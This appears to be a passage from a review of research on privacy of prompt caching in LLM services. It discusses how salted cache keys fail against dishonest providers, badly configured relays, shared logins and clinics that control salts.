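Nearly all of this work assumes an honest provider. Zhou and colleagues observe that most research centred on the model trusts the provider and so does not examine the boundary between customer and provider. Cryptographic methods and protected hardware can reduce the need for that trust, but the researchers found none that a customer could adopt without the provider's cooperation. A salt does not protect against a dishonest provider, because the provider processes the text whatever the cache key contains.

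The same applies to a relay, which can read every prompt it forwards. Its customers also have no independent way to check which model answered. But the relays that Sun and colleagues tested do not fit well in the attacker class that Zhou and colleagues define for providers and intermediaries, because their design leaked information between customers whether or not the relays gained anything from it. A threat model that divides companies into honest and dishonest can omit an honest company that has configured its service badly.

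Researchers also usually assume that the attacker cannot log in as the victim, and Sun and Xiao state this explicitly. Someone with a stolen password, or a relative who uses the same login, has the victim's salt and so shares the victim's cache. Salts also don't protect patients from the clinic, because its server assigns the salts and receives every question before the engine does.
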